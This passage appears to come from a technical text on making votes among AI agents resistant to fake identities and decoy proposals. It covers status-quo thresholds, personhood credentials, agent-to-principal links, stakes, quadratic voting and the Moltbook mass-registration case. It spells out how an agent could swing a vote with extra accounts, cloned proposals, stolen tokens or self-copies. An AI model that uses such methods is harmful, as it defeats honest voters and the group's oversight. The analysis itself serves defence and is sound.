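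## How do defences against duplicate identities compare with clone-proof rules?

Clone-proof rules protect against decoy proposals, and identity checks protect against duplicate voters. A group that lets agents write the options and can't control who registers needs both, because an agent that can't use one kind of duplicate can often switch to the other.

Identity checks are never perfect, so some designs accept that a few fake voters will get through and limit the damage they can do.

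### Can a vote tolerate some fake voters?

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that no online community can find all of its Sybil identities. They use the status quo as a safe default, and a proposal replaces it only with enough votes to prove that most honest voters want the change. They look for rules with two properties:

- Safety means that fake voters can't bring about a change that the honest voters would have rejected by themselves.
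- Liveness means that honest voters can bring about any change if enough of them agree, however the fake voters vote.

Suppose a share s of the voters is fake. For safety, the worst case is that all of them vote for the change. Half of the honest voters make up (1 − s)/2 of the total, so to guarantee an honest majority the change needs more than this share of all votes:

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

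For liveness, the worst case is that all the fake voters oppose the change. The honest voters must then pass the threshold unaided:

1 − s > (1 + s)/2

This is possible only if s is below one third.

With 100 voters, of whom 20 are fake, a change needs at least 61 votes. If all 20 fake voters support it, at least 41 of the 80 honest voters must too. If the fake voters all oppose it, at least 61 honest voters, or 76%, must support it. The fake voters therefore can't force a change, but they can block one that 60 of the 80 honest voters want. If 33 of the 100 voters are fake, a change can still pass with the support of all 67 honest voters, but 34 fake voters can block any change.

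Conitzer's result in the previous section, which allowed little more than a coin toss, doesn't apply here because it concerns rules that treat all options alike, and this rule deliberately favours the status quo. Under this rule, an agent can also still use extra votes to block a change.

The approach needs a default that the group finds acceptable. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that every ballot should include the status quo, because whoever leaves it off has in effect vetoed it. In the database vote, this would mean adding an option to leave the records where they are. But doing nothing isn't always safe, because an attacker that wants a security hole to stay open only has to block the fix.

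The operator also needs to estimate s, the share of voters who are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters. If 20 out of 100 are fake, the true share could plausibly be as high as 28%, so a cautious operator would raise the threshold from 60% to 64%. The estimate is useful only if registration closes before the check, since an agent could otherwise add thousands of fake voters afterwards.

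### Does the status quo rule also resist clones?

For ranked ballots, Shahaf and colleagues first find the proposals that beat the status quo by the required supermajority. One of these wins if it also beats each of the others by a supermajority. If none does, the status quo stays in place.

Decoys don't help under this rule, because every voter ranks the original above them. But an agent can block a popular plan by submitting a copy that divides the voters, so the rule isn't clone-proof. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are fake and all 80 honest voters prefer plan A to the status quo. If an agent submits a second version of A and the honest voters split 40 to 40 between the two, neither version can get more than 60 votes against the other, even with all 20 fake votes, and the status quo stays.

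Shahaf and colleagues also describe a more permissive variant of the rule, in which every proposal that beats the status quo by the required supermajority is a joint winner. Both versions of A would then win, and the group would need another way to choose among the winners.

A separate rule applies when agents vote on a number, such as a limit on how many weeks a move may take. Suppose the current limit is four weeks and 12 agents vote on a new one, three of which are fake. The nine honest agents each want a different limit, from 3 to 11 weeks, so their median is 7. If the fake voters all ask for 50 weeks, the median rises to 8. Because this is above the current limit, the rule discards the top quarter of votes as if they were fake and takes the median of the rest, which is 7 again. If the overall median were below the current limit, the rule would discard the lowest votes instead.

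### Virtual votes and abstention

In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) reach the same threshold by having the operator add virtual votes for the status quo before applying simple majority. If 20 of 100 voters are fake, the operator adds 20 virtual votes, one to cancel each fake vote. A change then needs more than half of 120 votes, or at least 61.

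With three or more options, virtual votes and a supermajority are no longer equivalent. Suppose 40 honest voters choose plan A, 36 choose plan B, and 24 fake voters also choose B. Under plurality, the operator would need 60 virtual votes for the status quo to stop B. If the fake voters then switched to the status quo, it would win by 84 votes to 76 even if every honest voter backed A. A supermajority requirement of 62% also stops B, and it lets the honest voters pass A if they all support it.

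Abstention makes safety and liveness harder to combine, because the honest voters who stay away may all oppose the change. Let u be the share of all registered voters who are honest but don't vote. To guarantee a majority of all honest voters, including those who abstain, the change still needs votes from more than (1 + s)/2 of the register. Only 1 − s − u of the register can supply honest votes, so the condition for liveness becomes:

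1 − s − u > (1 + s)/2, or 3s + 2u < 1

In the vote with 20 fakes, honest voters can still pass a change if 19 of them abstain, but not if 20 do. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better without assumptions about who abstains. If the honest voters who take part are a random sample of all honest voters, the condition relaxes to 3s + u < 1, so up to 39 can abstain.

Neither condition allows for the low turnouts common in online votes. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. AI agents can vote whenever they are asked, so abstention may matter less. But an attacker that can take honest agents offline will choose those that disagree with it, and then the stricter condition applies.

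### Personhood credentials

The alternative is to give each principal only one vote. A personhood credential lets people prove to an online service that they are human without revealing who they are. In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a user gives evidence to an issuer, receives a credential, and shows it to service providers. To protect a vote, the issuer must also make sure that nobody gets two credentials.

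Humanode scans faces in 3D to check that its participants are human and distinct, and Idena uses a Turing test for the same purpose. A Turing test offers less protection as language models get better at passing it.

Under a good system, an extra vote requires another person, but that person may not care about the vote and may be willing to sell or lend their credential. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, point out that the protection holds only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

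Finding a credential issuer is also hard. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites two old objections to a central authority: hardly any institution has the trust of users worldwide, and requests for sensitive information scare people away. A group could accept credentials from several issuers, but one person might then collect one from each.

Personhood credentials certify people, not their agents, and one person can run many agents. *Clear Human Web* proposes that a person vouch for programs within a fixed quota. This shows a website only that some person has vouched for the program. For a vote, the quota would have to be one, or the system would have to count all of a person's agents as one voter.

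### Agents tied to a responsible principal

Reid and colleagues recommend both giving each person at most one root credential and visibly linking every agent to the person or organisation behind it. A reputation system could then, for example, ignore ten endorsements that all come from agents of the same principal. In a vote, the operator could use the same link to count ten ballots from one principal's agents as one.

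Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin" identity to mean linking an AI agent's actions to a human, and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. They propose that AI agents act through a new kind of company, owned by a human and run by AI systems. Every official action would carry a digital certificate that can be traced to the owner. Their concern is legal liability, so a vote would need a further rule to stop one owner from setting up ten companies and claiming ten votes.

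*SAGA* (2025), a security design for AI agents, uses a central provider to keep a register to which only users can add agents. If an agent copies itself, the copy has the original's identity and keys, so it can do whatever the original could but has no new identity to vote with. *SAGA* concludes that unique registration prevents Sybil attacks. In an election, this holds only if the operator counts users or allows each user one registered agent, because otherwise one person could register ten agents and cast ten votes.

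Web Bot Auth, another technical standard, lets automated programs sign their requests to websites, but it is poorly suited to preventing duplicate identities because it identifies the machine and not the person responsible for it. *Toward Web 4.0* found 13 proposed standards written directly for AI agents on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, only two of which had reached final status.

Linking agents to principals makes extra identities harder to obtain because the attacker needs another accountable principal for each one. This defence fails if principals can easily create subsidiaries, or if an attacker takes over agents that belong to other people. *SAGA* limits how long a hijacked agent's access tokens last and how often the attacker can use them, but a single use is enough to cast a vote.

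Where such links don't exist, Reid and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns in account data and behaviour, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews. This could be unreliable in a vote among AI agents, because honest agents that run on the same model may submit very similar ballots, and an attacker can vary the wording and the lower rankings on its ballots.

### How many accounts did one agent register on Moltbook?

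Moltbook had almost no defences against duplicate identities in early 2026. Wiz put the average at 88 agents per human owner, but one security researcher may have raised that average considerably.

eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026) reports a post in which Gal Nagli said that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. The site claimed just over 1.5 million agents at the time. A few days later, Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that Nagli had directed his agent to register one million, when the site's total stood at more than 1.6 million. The two figures may reflect different dates, and both come from Nagli himself.

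If the site's total included all one million accounts, one agent had created about 60% of its registered agents. The other owners would then have had about 35 agents each, not 88. Even the lower figure of 500,000 would have been about a third of the total, roughly the share at which fake voters can block any change under the status quo rule. Nagli was testing the site's security, and none of these reports says that he used the accounts to vote.

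The number of owners is also uncertain. Wiz counted about 17,000 owner records containing email addresses and social media handles, but one person can have several of each.

Linking accounts to people would not have stopped an intruder from voting with stolen logins. Wiz found that the database exposed the login tokens of every registered agent, so an intruder could have voted through accounts with real, separate owners. Wiz could also edit existing posts, and it warned that the exposure raised doubts about the integrity of votes and scores. The site's maintainers fixed these faults within hours of hearing about them.

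### Stakes and fees

A group can also charge for votes by requiring a deposit for each identity, weighting votes by the money each voter locks up, or collecting a fee for every ballot.

If votes are proportional to money, an agent gains nothing by dividing its money among many identities. But a rich principal can then outvote everyone else. As of 2023, according to Maleki and colleagues, the service Lido controlled about 30% of the currency staked on Ethereum.

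Maleki and colleagues also compare the cost of influence over time, using C(k, T) for the lowest cost of keeping the influence of k separate participants through T rounds. C(k, T) grows more slowly than k·T if influence adds up and an attacker can divide a resource, move it between identities and reuse it, as with a stake. To make the cost grow at least in proportion to k·T, the group needs a resource that voters can't transfer or save for later, such as a person's live attention, and each extra participant must need a separate source of it.

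Suppose a group holds 50 votes and an agent wants 100 extra identities in each. With a refundable deposit of $10 per identity, the agent locks up $1,000 until the end and loses only the use of the money. With a fee of $1 per ballot, it spends $5,000. But honest voters have to pay the fee too, and how well it deters duplicates depends on how it compares with the value of winning (see the section on costly voting).

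A fee on identities also does little to protect a Borda count. In the previous section's vote against 99 honest agents, a fee of $10 per extra identity would mean the attacker pays $990 for 99 extra voters, but the attacker could win with 99 free decoy proposals instead. The group could charge for proposals as well, but this might discourage honest agents from submitting good ones.

### Why quadratic voting rewards splitting

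Quadratic voting lets voters show how strongly they feel. Each voter has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on one question uses v² credits. One vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. Each extra vote uses more credits than the last, which discourages voters from spending everything on one issue unless they care about it a great deal.

The same price makes it profitable to split an identity. A voter with a budget of B credits can cast √B votes. If it divides the budget equally among k identities, the total is:

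k·√(B/k) = √(k·B)

One identity can buy 10 votes with 100 credits. Dividing the same credits among four identities buys 20 votes, and dividing them among 100 buys 100 votes. If each new identity comes with its own 100 credits, four identities can cast 40 votes.

Splitting money among several identities gains nothing when votes are proportional to money, but it gains votes under quadratic voting, which therefore depends much more heavily on reliable identities. Shahaf and colleagues suggest that a group might ignore its most heavily weighted voters, up to the estimated share of fakes, but they leave the details to future research. This would also silence some honest people with strong feelings, whom quadratic voting is meant to help.

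### Who should count as one voter?

Even with a perfect identity system, a group has to decide what counts as a voter. Suppose one company operates three agents for Ann, two for Ben and one for itself, all on the same model. A second company operates one agent for Carol on another model. If the group counts running instances, there are seven voters. If it counts models or operators, there are two. If it counts the people and organisations that the agents serve, there are four: Ann, Ben, Carol and the first company.

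Arbel and colleagues raise the same question with a story about an AI assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent or 18. The answer doesn't matter for thin identity, because all 18 serve the same user. For other purposes, they want "thick" identity, which separates AI agents by their goals. Copies can share a goal, but two instances of the same model can also have conflicting goals.

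The best unit depends partly on the purpose of the vote. When a group votes on a factual question, the votes are evidence, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose nine copies of one model support a diagnosis and three different models support another. If the copies' errors were as correlated as those in the repeated reports in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, their nine votes would carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. If the other three models were independent and equally accurate, the diagnosis they support would have more evidence behind it.

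The case for counting copies separately is strongest when the copies represent different people. Suppose nine tenants ask their assistants to vote on when building work should start, and all nine assistants run on the same model. The tenants still have nine separate interests, so discounting their votes would penalise them for choosing a popular product.

A discount would also be easy to exploit. An agent could slightly change its model and claim it was a different one. If all copies of a model shared a fixed amount of influence, an opponent could run its own agent on the same model and take some of that influence. This resembles copying a rival's proposal to split its vote under plurality.

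For votes about preferences, it therefore makes sense to give each user one full vote, even if some users share a model. For votes about facts, an operator could ask several different models and limit the weight of each. Many votes involve both facts and preferences. The agents in the database vote might disagree about which plan is more likely to lose data, or about how much a month of disruption matters to the people they serve. An operator could let them settle the factual question first and then vote on the plans.

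Giving each user a vote doesn't prevent a widely used model from favouring one side on many ballots at once. Reid and colleagues treat reliance on a few common models as a risk, and note that in an open environment nobody can verify how widespread that reliance is. Users could catch some errors by checking their agent's ballot before it is counted.

Counting operators would be simpler because there are fewer of them to verify. But it would give a company that represents 10,000 users the same influence as one that represents a single user, and companies might vote for their own interests rather than their users'.

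None of this settles what to do about an agent that acts for nobody else. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that ignoring digital minds' own moral claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. For example, humans need many years to raise a new voter, while a digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself before an election. If every copy had a full vote, the mind that copied itself fastest could win.

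Dividing the original's vote among its copies would remove the incentive to make copies for an election, but it would seem less fair as the copies gained their own memories and interests. Another option would be to fix the list of voters long before the vote, although a patient agent could still make its copies early. Today's groups of agents can mostly avoid this problem by giving votes to the people and organisations they serve.

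### Comparing the defences

The table uses the vote in which 99 honest agents rank a above b, and the agent that wrote b is entitled to one vote. Each number is the smallest total of decoys and extra identities that makes b win. We assume that verification never fails and that principals don't cooperate.

| Design | Decoys only | Extra voters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Borda | 99 | 99 | 18 |
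| Clone-proof rule | b can't win | 99 | 99 |
| Borda with verified voters | 99 | b can't win | 99 |
| Borda with verified voters and one proposal per principal | b can't win | b can't win | b can't win |
| Clone-proof rule with verified voters | b can't win | b can't win | b can't win |

Verifying voters' identities doesn't protect the Borda count from decoys, because an agent can write a decoy without a false identity. In the original database vote, B′ would still have made B win if all five agents had had separate, verified principals.

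Limiting each principal to one proposal removes the author's decoys, but only if the operator knows which accounts belong to the same principal. If the operator allows one proposal per account without checking who owns the accounts, each extra account gives the attacker both a vote and a decoy. With ten accounts, the attacker has ten votes and ten versions of b. Nine extra accounts are therefore enough, because 10 × 10 is more than 99.

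The limit also fails when real principals collude. Suppose p of 100 verified principals support b. One of them submits b and each of the others submits a decoy, while the remaining principals all prefer a. Under the Borda count, b wins if:

p² > 100 − p

Ten principals can therefore defeat the other 90. Under a clone-proof rule, they would need 51.

Agents may not need to coordinate to get around a proposal limit. In the database vote, B has two supporters. If one submits B, the other can use its only proposal to submit B′, and B wins without either agent breaking the limit. The limit also restricts honest agents, since an agent with two good ideas has to leave one out. An operator could at least let agents replace a proposal with a better version until the deadline.

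A clone-proof rule also depends less on perfect identity checks. An attacker who submits one proposal per account can win the Borda count if the checks miss nine false accounts, but would need them to miss 99 to win under the clone-proof rule.

Inside one organisation, the operator usually knows which agents it started and whom they serve, so it can easily verify the voters. It then only has to change the program that counts the votes.

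In an open environment, where some fake voters are likely to get through, a group could combine a clone-proof rule with a status quo threshold. It would first choose a plan by ranked pairs, then adopt it only if more than (1 + s)/2 of the voters preferred it to the status quo. In the earlier example with two versions of A, one version would win the first stage and then beat the status quo with at least 80 of the 100 votes. Fake voters could still influence which plan reached the second stage. But if the estimate of s was high enough and every honest voter took part, the fake voters couldn't push through a plan that most honest voters considered worse than no change.
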